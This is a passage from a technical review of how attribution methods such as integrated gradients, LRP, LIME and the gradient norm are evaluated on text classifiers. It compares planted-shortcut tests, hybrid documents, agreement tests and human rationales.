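Higher is better in all four columns, because this version of sufficiency measures how much of the output the kept tokens preserve. Random scores now come last on sufficiency, as they should, but integrated gradients only matches them on comprehensiveness for Mistral. In the SST-2 curves for Llama, most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the words were counted as important. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context or the methods put their top tokens in the wrong order.

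Grad-ELLM's lead in comprehensiveness is weaker than it looks. For Llama, it comes entirely from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions where scores are several times larger than on the other datasets. Without BoolQ, DeepLIFT is slightly ahead. Huang and Chan also tuned the number of layers Grad-ELLM uses separately for each dataset and model, based on its results on the same two measures. The repair itself doesn't depend on this, but as they acknowledge, it doesn't solve the off-distribution problem, since no real text contains embeddings of zero.

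They also ran a version of the test that reuses the original text's attention weights for every altered text. This matters for methods such as DecompX, which hold those weights fixed. In the "not good" example, DecompX's score of zero for "not" would be exactly right if the test reused the weights but badly wrong if it recomputed them. Neither Huang and Chan nor Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested DecompX, but running both versions on a BERT classifier would show how much accuracy it loses by holding the attention weights fixed.

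## Tests where the right answer is known

In a masking test, nobody knows which tokens the classifier used. If researchers build the data, they can make a classifier depend on certain tokens and then check whether a method finds them. For example, they could deliberately train a classifier to rely on a critic's signature, as the Penrose classifier did.

### Planting a shortcut

For *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, researchers at Google planted artificial tokens in three datasets: film reviews from SST-2 and IMDB, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or harmless. In the simplest version, a single token determined the label, with #0 always meaning label 0 and #1 label 1. In the "token in context" version, #0 and #1 determined the label only if another special token was present. In the "ordered pair" version, both #0 and #1 appeared, and the first one determined the label.

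To make an ordered-pair example, the researchers picked a random text and a random order, inserted the two tokens in that order at most 50 tokens apart, and set the label according to the order, whatever the text said. These examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that a special token on its own did not reliably indicate the label.

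They then checked that the classifiers had learned the shortcut. In test sets where every text contained one, the BERT models were right at least 99.7% of the time. Models trained only on the original data were right 50% of the time, so the rest of the text gave no useful information about the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points. A stricter version, in which the shortcut always contradicted the original label, gave very similar results for the attribution methods.

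The main measure is precision, the share of the planted tokens that a method ranks first (for single tokens) or in the top two (for the others). The table gives the results on SST-2 for BERT and an LSTM. The integrated gradients scores are for the logit. [UNK] stands for an unknown word.

| Method | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, pair | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
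| Gradient norm (L2) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zeros | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients, [MASK] for BERT, [UNK] for LSTM | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, [PAD] | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

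The gradient norm was almost perfect on BERT. Its lowest precision across all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut was 0.87, for the token in context on IMDB's long reviews. On the LSTM, it found only about half of the tokens in the two-token shortcuts. Gradient×Input failed on BERT but found every single-token shortcut on the LSTM. Its LSTM precision on IMDB fell from 1.00 for the single token to 0.35 for the token in context, so testing only the simplest shortcut would have made it look perfect on the LSTM.

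For integrated gradients on BERT, the baseline mattered far more than the number of steps. Precision on the ordered pair in SST-2 ranged from 0.14 with a [PAD] baseline to 0.71 with [MASK], while going from 100 to 1,000 steps changed almost nothing. Explaining the probability instead of the logit lowered the single-token result with [MASK] from 0.71 to 0.48.

### The right token with the wrong sign

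On BERT, integrated gradients with a zero baseline had exactly the same precision as Gradient×Input in all nine combinations, for logits and probabilities alike. We would expect this if the path shrank each token's whole embedding towards zero. Layer normalisation undoes the shrinking, so the gradient at a fraction t of the way is 1/t times the gradient at the text itself. With m steps, every token's score is then

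IG = (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) × Gradient×Input

The factor is about 5.2 for 100 steps and 7.5 for 1,000. Since it is the same for every token, the ranking doesn't change.

Layer normalisation would also explain why both methods did so badly. It makes a token's 768 products cancel almost completely, so the sign of the small remainder means little. The ranks fit this explanation. Gradient×Input ranked the single planted token first in 29% of the SST-2 texts, but its average rank across all the texts was 17. Its average rank in the other 71% must therefore have been about 24, which is at or near the bottom because the texts average about 20 tokens. The method singled out the right token but often ranked it as the strongest evidence against the label.

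The gradient norm avoids this problem because it has no sign. The missing sign doesn't lower its score here, as it does in a masking test, because the planted tokens always support the label and the classifier needs little else in the text. The gradient norm's success on BERT therefore doesn't mean it could separate "slow" from "moving" in a mixed review.

A planted token is also unusually easy to find, because it decides the label alone or with one other token. If a method misses it, a developer shouldn't rely on that method to look for shortcuts in a similar classifier. A method that finds it may still divide credit poorly in an ordinary review, where the evidence may be a dozen words that each move the logit slightly, some in opposite directions. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* therefore recommends the gradient norm to someone who suspects that a simple combination of tokens determines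 BERT's label. The results also come from a single training run of each model.

The comparison did not include DecompX. The token in context would be a particularly useful test for it, because the context token favours neither label and only determines whether #0 or #1 counts. If BERT does this by changing how strongly [CLS] attends to #0, DecompX could miss the context token, as it misses "not" in the "not good" example.

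### When the data define the right answer

In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used natural words instead of artificial tokens. They took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of well-known books and wrote each in a female, a male and a non-binary version. For example, "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Uncle". They trained BERT to tell the versions apart and counted only the words that differ between versions as correct answers.

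The attribution methods' results depended on how much of BERT the researchers had trained on the new task, and improved particularly when that training included the embedding layers. Wilming and colleagues attribute the remaining errors in the less thoroughly trained models partly to gender bias from pretraining.

This makes it hard to blame a low score on the method. If pretraining had left BERT with an association between "heart" and women, a faithful method would give "heart" a score, and the test would count that as an error. Wilming and colleagues accept this because they aim to test whether a method highlights words statistically related to the label, and they describe this as only one possible goal of an explanation. The planted shortcuts are a better test of faithfulness, because the accuracy checks show that the model depends on the planted tokens.

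### Mixed documents

Joining real texts with different labels avoids artificial tokens. In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) shuffled the sentences of a test set and joined them in groups of ten. A classifier labelled each hybrid document, and an attribution method scored a hit if the word it ranked highest came from a text with that label. For instance, if the classifier labels a mixture of newsgroup messages "electronics", the highest-ranked word should come from an electronics message.

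Poerner and colleagues used newsgroup messages with 20 topics and Yelp reviews with two labels, and tested recurrent and convolutional networks, since this was before BERT. For the LSTM on newsgroups, a random word was a hit 22% of the time. The gradient norm scored 25%, integrated gradients 60%, DeepLIFT 78% and LRP 79%. LIMSSE, a variant of LIME that they introduced in the same paper, scored highest, at 83%. On the convolutional network, integrated gradients and LRP both scored 89%.

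Poerner and colleagues think the gradient norm failed because it can't separate evidence for a label from evidence against it. Hybrid documents contain plenty of both, unlike texts with a planted shortcut. For LRP and DeepLIFT, they held the recurrent networks' gates constant, much as DecompX holds attention weights constant, and both methods still did well. They ran integrated gradients with 50 steps and a zero baseline, and suspect the LSTM needed more steps.

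Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024), in *TextFocus*, brought the idea to transformers and took every token's score into account. They join an equal number of sentences from a target class and from other classes, with a separator between sentences, and use only sentences that the model classifies correctly on their own. In the target sentences, positive scores count as correct and negative ones as wrong, and in the other sentences the reverse holds. After dividing each sentence's totals by its length, they compute

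TextFocus = correct attribution / all attribution

Suppose a mixture contains one positive and one negative review, and the method has to explain "positive". If the positive review receives 0.6 in positive scores and 0.2 in negative ones, while the negative review receives 0.1 and 0.5, the result is (0.6 + 0.5)/(0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.79. The paper's formula keeps the minus signs on the negative scores, but the calculation only makes sense with absolute values. Scores with random signs give about 0.5. Mariotti and colleagues ran integrated gradients on an untrained model and got 0.51, compared with 0.91 for the trained one.

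They compared six methods on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The tasks were to classify sentiment in SST-2 and IMDB, and six emotions in tweets. Each mixture had four sentences for SST-2 and the tweets, and two reviews for IMDB.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, [UNK] baseline | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| Gradient, Gradient×Input, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

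Mariotti and colleagues call integrated gradients the best method overall when computing time is considered, although LIME did better on IMDB. They chose the baseline for integrated gradients by comparing TextFocus scores, which gave it a small advantage, but it did well with every special token they tried. They tested six methods, which did not include DecompX, ALTI or LRP, so their ranking does not show how integrated gradients compares with decomposition.

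The gradient methods failed partly because the researchers scored each token by the mean of its gradient's entries. In the planted-shortcut test on SST-2 with BERT, the mean found only 41% of single tokens, while the norm found 99%. The signs of Gradient×Input's scores may have been unreliable here too, as they were in that test. DeepLIFT's fall from near the top in 2018 to chance level is more surprising, but its rules may be unsuited to attention and layer normalisation.

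TextFocus is a fairly coarse test. A method that gave +1 to every token of the target sentences and −1 to every other token would get a perfect score without identifying which words matter. This may be why integrated gradients looks much better here than in the planted-shortcut test, where it had to rank one or two particular tokens highest.

The right answer is also less certain than with a planted token. A positive review may contain criticism, and a faithful method would lose points for marking that criticism as negative. Poerner and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with hybrid documents, but argue that methods can still be compared even though the absolute numbers are unreliable. That seems reasonable for large gaps, such as 0.9 against 0.5, but less so for 0.852 against 0.830, because a method that detects such criticism better would lose more points.

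### Subject-verb agreement

Grammar can also determine which word an attribution method should identify. To choose between "is" and "are" in "the keys to the cabinet ___ on the table", a model has to use "keys" and ignore "cabinet". This resembles a choice between two labels, although predicting a word is not text classification in the usual sense. The test also doesn't require altering the text.

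Poerner and colleagues tested this on recurrent networks, which read only the words before the verb. When the LSTM chose the right verb form, LRP ranked the subject as the most relevant word in 86% of sentences and integrated gradients did so in 78%. LIMSSE, which did best on hybrid documents, reached only 67%, barely more than the 66% from always picking the word just before the verb. It learns from fragments of at most six words, so it can't detect connections between words farther apart.

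Arras and colleagues ran the test on transformers with about 28,500 Wikipedia sentences. Each sentence has at least one noun, like "cabinet", that comes between the subject and verb and has the opposite number to the subject. BERT receives the whole sentence with the verb masked, while GPT-2 and Llama receive only the part before the verb. The methods explain the logit of the predicted verb form minus the logit of the other form. The table gives the share of correctly predicted sentences in which one of the two highest-scoring tokens belongs to the subject.

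| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT2-small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.641 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| LRP | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| ALTI-Logit | not available | not available | 0.867 | 0.690 |
| Gradient norm | 0.775 | 0.555 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.292 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

Random scores do better on GPT-2 and Llama than on BERT because the texts are shorter, about 11 tokens on average instead of 30, so Gradient×Input on GPT2-small was no better than chance. The gradient norm tied for first place on BERT-base but barely beat chance on Llama. Arras and colleagues can't explain why the ranking changes so much between models whose components are mostly similar. A method's good result on BERT is therefore weak evidence that it will work on a newer language model, and vice versa.

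Even grammatical rules don't guarantee that we know the right answer. Poerner and colleagues give the example "few if any events in history", where "few" isn't the subject but is still a reasonable clue that the verb is plural. BERT may also find clues after the verb. Arras and colleagues also tried a measure that required scores to be positive for tokens inside the subject and zero or negative for all others. Most methods did worse than chance on it, and the researchers concluded that its assumption about signs was wrong.

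Mistakes in the reference answers can matter even more. The 2023 paper that introduced ALTI-Logit used a similar test, but it marked the first subject in each sentence as correct even when that subject belonged to a different verb. It reported a mean reciprocal rank (1 if the subject always ranks first, ½ if it always ranks second) of about 0.60 for ALTI-Logit on GPT2-small. With the corrected subjects, Arras and colleagues got 0.81.

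They tested neither DecompX nor integrated gradients, but LRP with their rules matches DecompX without biases, so that version of DecompX should reach about 0.69 on BERT-base, below both AttnLRP and the plain gradient norm. AttnLRP's lead over LRP, 0.087 on BERT-base and 0.081 on BERT-large, is a rough estimate of how much worse BERT's explanations get when a method holds the attention weights fixed. But on GPT2-small, LRP beat AttnLRP by 0.033, so letting the weights vary doesn't always help.

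## Agreement with human rationales

For ordinary reviews and posts, researchers often compare attribution scores with human rationales, the words that annotators marked as their reasons for a label. They do this because most texts contain no planted token or grammar rule that determines the right answer. The comparison measures how plausible the scores are. The annotators never see the classifier, so a mismatch may come from the classifier, the attribution method, the annotators or the comparison method.

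### How people mark their reasons

Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) published *HateXplain*, a hate speech dataset of about 20,000 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. According to Ballestero Ribó (2025), in *Explaining Word Interactions Using Integrated Directional Gradients*, three annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and the majority decided the final label. For hateful and offensive posts, the annotators also highlighted the words behind their judgement. Normal posts have no rationales, so this comparison can't include them.

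*ERASER* (2019) put seven datasets with labels and human-marked snippets into a common format and proposed measures of agreement with people and of faithfulness. One of the datasets, MovieReviews, has 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews in which annotators marked whole phrases.

Annotators' instructions differ between datasets. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) uses two sets of rationales for sentences from SST-2. For one set, about eight people per sentence, recruited online, chose a label and then marked the parts that supported it. For the other, two native speakers with linguistic training received the correct label and marked the evidence for it.

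Researchers also have to merge the annotators' marks. Suppose one person marks only a slur, another marks the slur and the group it insults, and a third marks the whole sentence. Ballestero Ribó counts a word if any of the three annotators marked it, which would make the whole sentence the rationale. Brandl and Eberle average the marks and use a threshold of one half, which would leave the slur and the group.

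Doubtful labels are a further problem because annotators' rationales justify the labels they chose. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) tested a model that disagreed with the label on 597 of 1,922 HateXplain posts. Two researchers reviewed these 597 posts and found 335 problematic, including posts labeled "normal" that contain derogatory language about a group. They didn't review posts where the model and the label agreed, so their count is weak evidence about the rest of the dataset.

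### Measuring the overlap

For example, an annotator might mark "is a real triumph" as the reason for giving the sentence "The plot drags but the ending is a real triumph" a positive label. If each word is one token, an attribution method might rank the words in the order triumph, real, ending, but, plot, drags, the, is, the, a.

To compute token F1, we keep the method's top k tokens, here k = 4. Precision is the share of the kept tokens that the annotator marked, and recall is the share of the marked tokens that the method kept. The two lists have "real" and "triumph" in common, so both are 2/4 and

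F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.5

Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of tokens that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either, which gives 2/6, or 0.33. For a single text, F1 = 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), so the two measures contain the same information. A variant called IOU-F1 counts an overlap as a match only if it exceeds 50%, so the example sentence would not count.

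An F1 of 0.5 looks better than it is. Four random tokens would reach 0.4 on average, and a method that simply kept all ten would reach 0.57, with a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 1. Brandl and Eberle therefore use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of tokens on which the two sides agree, and pₑ is the share expected if each marked its usual number of tokens at random. In the example, both mark "real" and "triumph" and both leave the same four words unmarked, so pₒ is 0.6. Since each marks four words out of ten, pₑ = 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, and kappa is only 0.17.

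The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) does not require a fixed k. One way to compute it is to average the precision at each marked word's place in the ranking. The marked words are in places 1, 2, 8 and 10, so the precisions are 1, 1, 3/8 and 4/10, and their average is 0.69. If "ending" and "but" came before "triumph" and "real", the average would fall to 0.40, although F1 at k = 4 would still be 0.5. Random orders would average 0.53 for this sentence. In a long text, the chance level is close to the share of marked tokens.

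Ballestero Ribó also reports agreement@k, which compares the method's top k tokens with the annotators' top k. A token in both lists counts 1, a token in only one counts ½, and the measure is the average over all tokens in either list. In the example, this gives (2 × 1 + 4 × ½)/6, or 0.67. Two lists with nothing in common would still score 0.5.

### Integrated gradients and its competitors

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020) was an early attempt to evaluate attribution methods on several properties, including faithfulness, and to compare their scores with the regions of a text that people marked. It covered three tasks and three model architectures. *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022), a thesis that includes the study, reports as its main finding that gradient-based methods were successful across tasks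 and architectures. That finding covers all the properties together, so it doesn't establish that gradient-based methods agree best with people.

Dhaini and colleagues compared eight methods on MovieReviews, using XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT. The table gives four of them.

| Method | IOU-F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.185 | 0.294 | 0.245 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.185 | 0.293 | 0.250 |
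| LIME | 0.185 | 0.294 | 0.249 |
| SHAP | 0.206 | 0.316 | 0.290 |

The four methods left out of the table had token F1 scores between 0.294 and 0.297. It would be surprising if seven different methods agreed with people almost equally well, unless none of them did much better than chance. The comparison doesn't include a random ranking to check this. If the annotators marked about a quarter of each review, a random ranking would have an AUPRC of about 0.25. Dhaini and colleagues conclude that SHAP's explanations align closely with human intuition, which seems too strong for an F1 of 0.316.

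The scores on HateXplain are much higher. Ballestero Ribó trained BERT to separate hateful posts from normal ones and explained the hateful posts that it classified correctly. The AUPRC was 0.75 for integrated gradients, 0.77 for SHAP and 0.81 for Integrated Directional Gradients (IDG), a related method that can also score phrases. Part of the difference from MovieReviews comes from the data, because the posts are short and the rationales are long, since they include every word that any annotator marked. In a 20-word post with eight marked words, ranking the words at random would give an average AUPRC of about 0.48. Neither comparison includes a figure for how well one annotator would predict another's marks, so it is hard to tell how much the scores could still improve.

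Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026), in *DMDINTEL*, also used posts from HateXplain, but not its human rationales. They asked GPT-4.1 to rank the words that mattered for each label and treated its lists as the correct answer. Their method, also called DMDINTEL, fits a linear rule that predicts a language model's internal vector at each token from the vector at the token before. It then extracts the rule's main patterns and scores a token by how far it moves the vector along five of them. The comparison method PCA replaces these patterns with the directions in which the vectors vary most. The table gives the share of GPT-4.1's words among each method's top ten for hateful posts.

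| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMDINTEL | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| PCA | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| SHAP | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

On these posts, DMDINTEL leads integrated gradients by three or four percentage points, and PCA beats it on Mistral, although Joshi and colleagues describe their method as far better than integrated gradients, SHAP and PCA. They also tried four versions of it and reported the best one for each setting, an advantage integrated gradients did not have.

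To check GPT-4.1's word rankings, Joshi and colleagues had two annotators rank the words of 100 hateful posts. They compared rankings using rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of a list and equals 1 for identical lists. The overlap was 0.62 between the two annotators and 0.54 between people and GPT-4.1. Against GPT-4.1, integrated gradients scored between 0.24 and 0.26, and DMDINTEL scored 0.25 or 0.26. Some of the gap between these scores and the agreement between people may reflect the length of the lists, since GPT-4.1 stopped when it ran out of influential words, while the methods supplied ten.

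### Words that the model lists itself

Brandl and Eberle asked four instruction-following language models (Gemma3-12B, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B) to classify a text and, if the answer was right, to list the words that supported it. These self-explanations are generated text, not attribution scores, and may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The results still show how much agreement with human rationales depends on the task.

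| Task | Kappa between models' lists and human rationales | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment in English film reviews | mostly 0.4 to 0.6 | |
| Forced labour: abuse of vulnerability | 0.12 to 0.17 | IoU 0.73 |
| Forced labour: abusive conditions | 0.19 to 0.27 | IoU 0.73 |
| Forced labour: excessive overtime | 0.21 to 0.48 | IoU 0.73 |
| Forced labour: physical and sexual violence | 0.27 to 0.41 | IoU 0.73 |
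| Climate claims | 0.12 to 0.24 | Kappa 0.36 |

The forced-labour data are news articles, averaging 945 tokens, in which annotators looked for signs of particular abuses. The figure of 0.73 covers all the signs together, comes from the 100 articles that two people annotated, and corresponds to an F1 of about 0.84. Kappa and F1 are nearly equal when people mark only a small part of a long text, so the annotators agreed with each other far better than any model agreed with them. For the climate task, annotators marked which parts of Wikipedia snippets supported or refuted a claim. Their kappa was only 0.36, so the gap between human and model agreement that the models' failings would have to explain is much smaller.

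Brandl and Eberle attribute the differences between tasks mainly to keywords. Reports of overtime contain words such as "hours" and "day", while an abuse of vulnerability may be implicit in a story. A film review is written to express an opinion, so its evidence is usually explicit.

On the film reviews and the forced-labour articles, LRP and Gradient×Input often gave the highest scores to tokens that human annotators don't mark. Some were markers that the model needs for processing, such as the one that opens the input, and others were publication details, such as "Reuters" and "CNN".

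None of these comparisons includes DecompX. The closest evidence is for LRP, because one version of it matches DecompX with the biases left out. A comparison of DecompX with human rationales should first drop [CLS] and the separator from the DecompX ranking.

### Forty-two readers and a hundred classifiers

Agreement with human rationales is harder to interpret because people give different reasons and similar classifiers work in different ways. In *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of variation using the openings of ten French-language press articles (five news reports and five opinion pieces). Up to 42 readers classified each text and highlighted the words behind their decision, using three colours for slightly important, important and very important words.

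Bogaert and colleagues fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French BERT-style model, 100 times on the same 8,000 articles. They changed only the random seed, which affected the order of the training texts. All 100 models labeled eight of the ten texts correctly. The researchers then explained the correct predictions with a version of LRP that Chefer, Gur and Wolf published in 2021. This version differs from the one that matches DecompX.

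Variation was measured by correlating each explanation with the average of all the others in its group and then averaging these correlations. People agreed with each other more than the models did when only the most important word of each explanation counted, but the models agreed more when all the words counted. As more words counted, the models' correlations rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 for news and to between 0.4 and 0.5 for opinion pieces. People, by contrast, were slightly more consistent about opinion pieces than about news.

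Bogaert and colleagues conclude that the models' explanations are not systematically more variable than the human ones. They tested one task, one model type and ten texts, which they drew from the 16 (out of 60) that all 26 journalism students had classified the same way. Readers' reasons probably vary more when the label is hard to decide, so human variation on ordinary texts may be larger.

A classifier's F1 against a human rationale depends partly on its random seed, even when the seed doesn't change its predictions. The version of LRP in this study always gives the same scores for the same model, so the variation between seeds must come from the models' weights. The models may have relied on different words, or LRP may have turned small differences in weights into large differences in scores.

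Bogaert and colleagues then sorted the LRP scores into four levels, with as many words at each level as in the readers' highlights. This brought the models' consistency closer to the readers', both for the top word and for all words. But the correlations only measure agreement within each group, so models and readers can be equally consistent and still mark different words, as happened here. In one opinion piece, readers marked judgemental verbs such as "gausser" (mock), while LRP favoured connectives such as "toutefois" (however). Bogaert and colleagues also warn that ties between scores can raise a correlation on their own.

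### Telling the causes apart

The low agreement on the sentence about the ending has at least five possible causes. Three of them concern only the comparison, so we can examine them without running the classifier.

The cut-off is the easiest to check. With k = 2, the method keeps "triumph" and "real", precision rises to 1, and F1 becomes 0.67. If F1 changes sharply with k, or if AUPRC is well above chance while F1 is low, the cut-off is distorting the result. For this reason, Ballestero Ribó computed agreement@k for every k from 1 to 15. Higher values of k are less informative because the two lists have to overlap more as k approaches the length of the text.

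The annotator marked "is" and "a" only because they belong to the phrase, so a method that scores single tokens need not rank them highly. If we remove such function words from both the rationale and the ranking, "real" and "triumph" remain in the rationale, the method ranks them first and second, and F1 at k = 2 is 1. We can also count a hit whenever the top-ranked token falls inside a marked phrase. If agreement improves greatly under either rule, the ranking and the rationale probably differed more in form than in the evidence they identified. Bogaert and colleagues also found this difference in form, with readers marking fewer and longer stretches of text than LRP.

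We can measure disagreement among annotators by comparing each person's marks with those of the rest, using the same metric as for the attribution method. If people reach an F1 of 0.55 with one another and the method reaches 0.5 with them, annotator disagreement could account for most of the method's disagreement with people. The forced-labour annotators agreed with one another too well for this to be the main cause in their case.

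The other two causes are harder to separate. Either the classifier relied on "ending" and "but", and the attribution is correct, or it relied on the annotator's words, and the attribution is wrong. Masking can help us tell which. Suppose masking "ending" and "but" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.60, while masking "is" and "a" leaves it at 0.94. The classifier then used evidence that the annotator didn't mark. The reverse result would be evidence against the method. We should mask the same number of tokens in both tests.

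Brandl and Eberle ran a version of this test. They masked tokens from the human rationales, the models' own lists, LRP and Gradient×Input, and measured how much the correct answer's lead over the alternative shrank. For the first few tokens, masking those from the human rationales and the models' lists reduced the lead more than masking those from LRP. LRP seems to have missed evidence that both people and models had identified.

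Human rationales have no order, so Brandl and Eberle used a search to create one. At each step, the search tried the remaining marked tokens and masked those that lowered the model's lead most. For LRP, they masked tokens in the order of its scores. The order of the human rationales was therefore based on information about the model that was unavailable to both the annotators and LRP. Masking the tokens in the models' own lists had a much smaller effect when their order was random. A fair test of LRP would apply the same search to its top tokens or mask whole sets of equal size.

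Every masking test has weaknesses, so it also helps to know how well a method finds planted tokens. If integrated gradients misses a planted token that decides the label, as it often did on BERT with a zero baseline, its disagreement with people is weak evidence that the classifier uses strange words. Retraining the classifier with several seeds is another check. If masking shows that all the retrained classifiers depend on the same words but their scores still vary, the attribution method is the more likely cause.

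### Should agreement count in a method's favour?

*ERASER* treats agreement with people as one measure of a rationale's quality. The best argument for using it to compare attribution methods is that a classifier that works well on varied texts probably uses much of the evidence that people recognise, at least for tasks such as sentiment. Random errors in the attribution scores will then usually lower the agreement, so if two methods are applied to the same classifier, the one that agrees better with people is more likely to be right. Agreement is also useful to users in itself, because a moderator who has to check hundreds of decisions can do little with scores spread over commas and news-agency names.

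The strongest objection is that a method can agree with people without using any information about the classifier. Mathew and colleagues gathered their posts by searching for words and word pairs commonly associated with hate. A program that highlighted such words would probably agree well with the HateXplain rationales, but its output would be the same for every classifier. A faithful method would score lower for exposing a shortcut, such as the signature in the Penrose example. The argument from the classifier's accuracy fails in these cases because the test texts may contain the same shortcut.

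Measurements support the objection. In Ballestero Ribó's tests, IDG agreed best with people but was the least faithful of the three methods. Removing its top words lowered the classifier's confidence by an average of 0.08 over all thresholds, compared with 0.10 for integrated gradients and 0.13 for SHAP. Joshi and colleagues found a similar conflict on hateful posts. Masking the top tokens from integrated gradients reduced accuracy by 51% on Llama and 57% on Qwen, while masking DMDINTEL's reduced it by 46% and 44%, even though DMDINTEL had found more of GPT-4.1's words. On Mistral, DMDINTEL did better on both tests. These differences are not large, but they show that ranking methods by plausibility can't replace ranking them by faithfulness.

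The objection seems to rule out using agreement with human rationales to choose a method for debugging, but it is weaker when the aim is to judge the classifier. Once a method has passed other tests of faithfulness, low agreement is a reason to check whether the classifier relies on shortcuts, and high agreement is mildly reassuring.

Developers can also try to make the classifier itself agree more closely with human rationales. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019) trained convolutional classifiers to attend to the passages that annotators had marked. Human judges found that the passages these classifiers selected supported the decisions better than those selected by classifiers with ordinary attention. This is an improvement if the classifier now bases its predictions on those passages, but attention weights can match human marks while other parts of the network determine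 the label. The judges assessed only how well the passages supported the decisions. Masking the passages and rerunning the classifier would show whether its predictions depended on them.

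## Disagreement between methods and the limits of one score per token

Attribution methods often rank tokens differently for the same prediction. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) measured these differences on DistilBERT and on a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads text in both directions. They trained each model three times on each of five datasets and explained each trained model's predictions on 500 test texts. The methods included LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. The last two approximate SHAP; Grad-SHAP builds on integrated gradients and Deep-SHAP builds on DeepLIFT.

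They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of token pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.1 means the methods agree on the order of about 55% of the pairs.

| Methods compared | DistilBERT, SST-2 | DistilBERT, IMDb | DistilBERT, SNLI | BiLSTM, SST-2 | BiLSTM, IMDb | BiLSTM, SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
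| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.22 |

The values for DistilBERT are low partly because τ counts every pair of tokens equally. Suppose two methods agree exactly on the top three of 20 tokens and put the other 17 in unrelated orders. The 54 of 190 pairs that include a top-three token match, the rest cancel out on average, and τ is 0.28. In a review of 150 tokens, the same agreement gives a τ of only 0.04. The IMDb results are therefore weak evidence about whether methods agree on the tokens a user would look at. But SST-2 sentences average about 20 tokens, and most pairs of methods score well below 0.28 on them with DistilBERT, so those methods probably disagree about the top tokens too.

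Some of these methods may also work badly on transformers. In the TextFocus test by Mariotti and colleagues, DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP did no better than chance on DistilBERT. A method whose scores are close to random can agree only with a method that shares its calculation. This would explain why the same methods agree much better on the BiLSTM.

### Preferences for certain words and positions

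Some of the disagreement is systematic. In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) trained DistilBERT to judge entailment between sentences and examined the four tokens that each of six methods ranked highest. The methods were LIME, a version of SHAP, the plain gradient, Gradient×Input, and integrated gradients with and without a final multiplication by the input. For Gradient×Input and both versions of integrated gradients, about 10% of the top tokens were punctuation marks. Nearly every sentence in the data ends with a full stop, so the classifier is unlikely to have used full stops to tell the labels apart.

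The methods also chose different words within the same phrase. In 1,951 determiner-noun phrases, such as "the dog", the plain gradient picked the noun. In 899 of these, Gradient×Input picked the determiner. A token-level comparison counts these 899 cases as disagreements, although both methods picked the same phrase.

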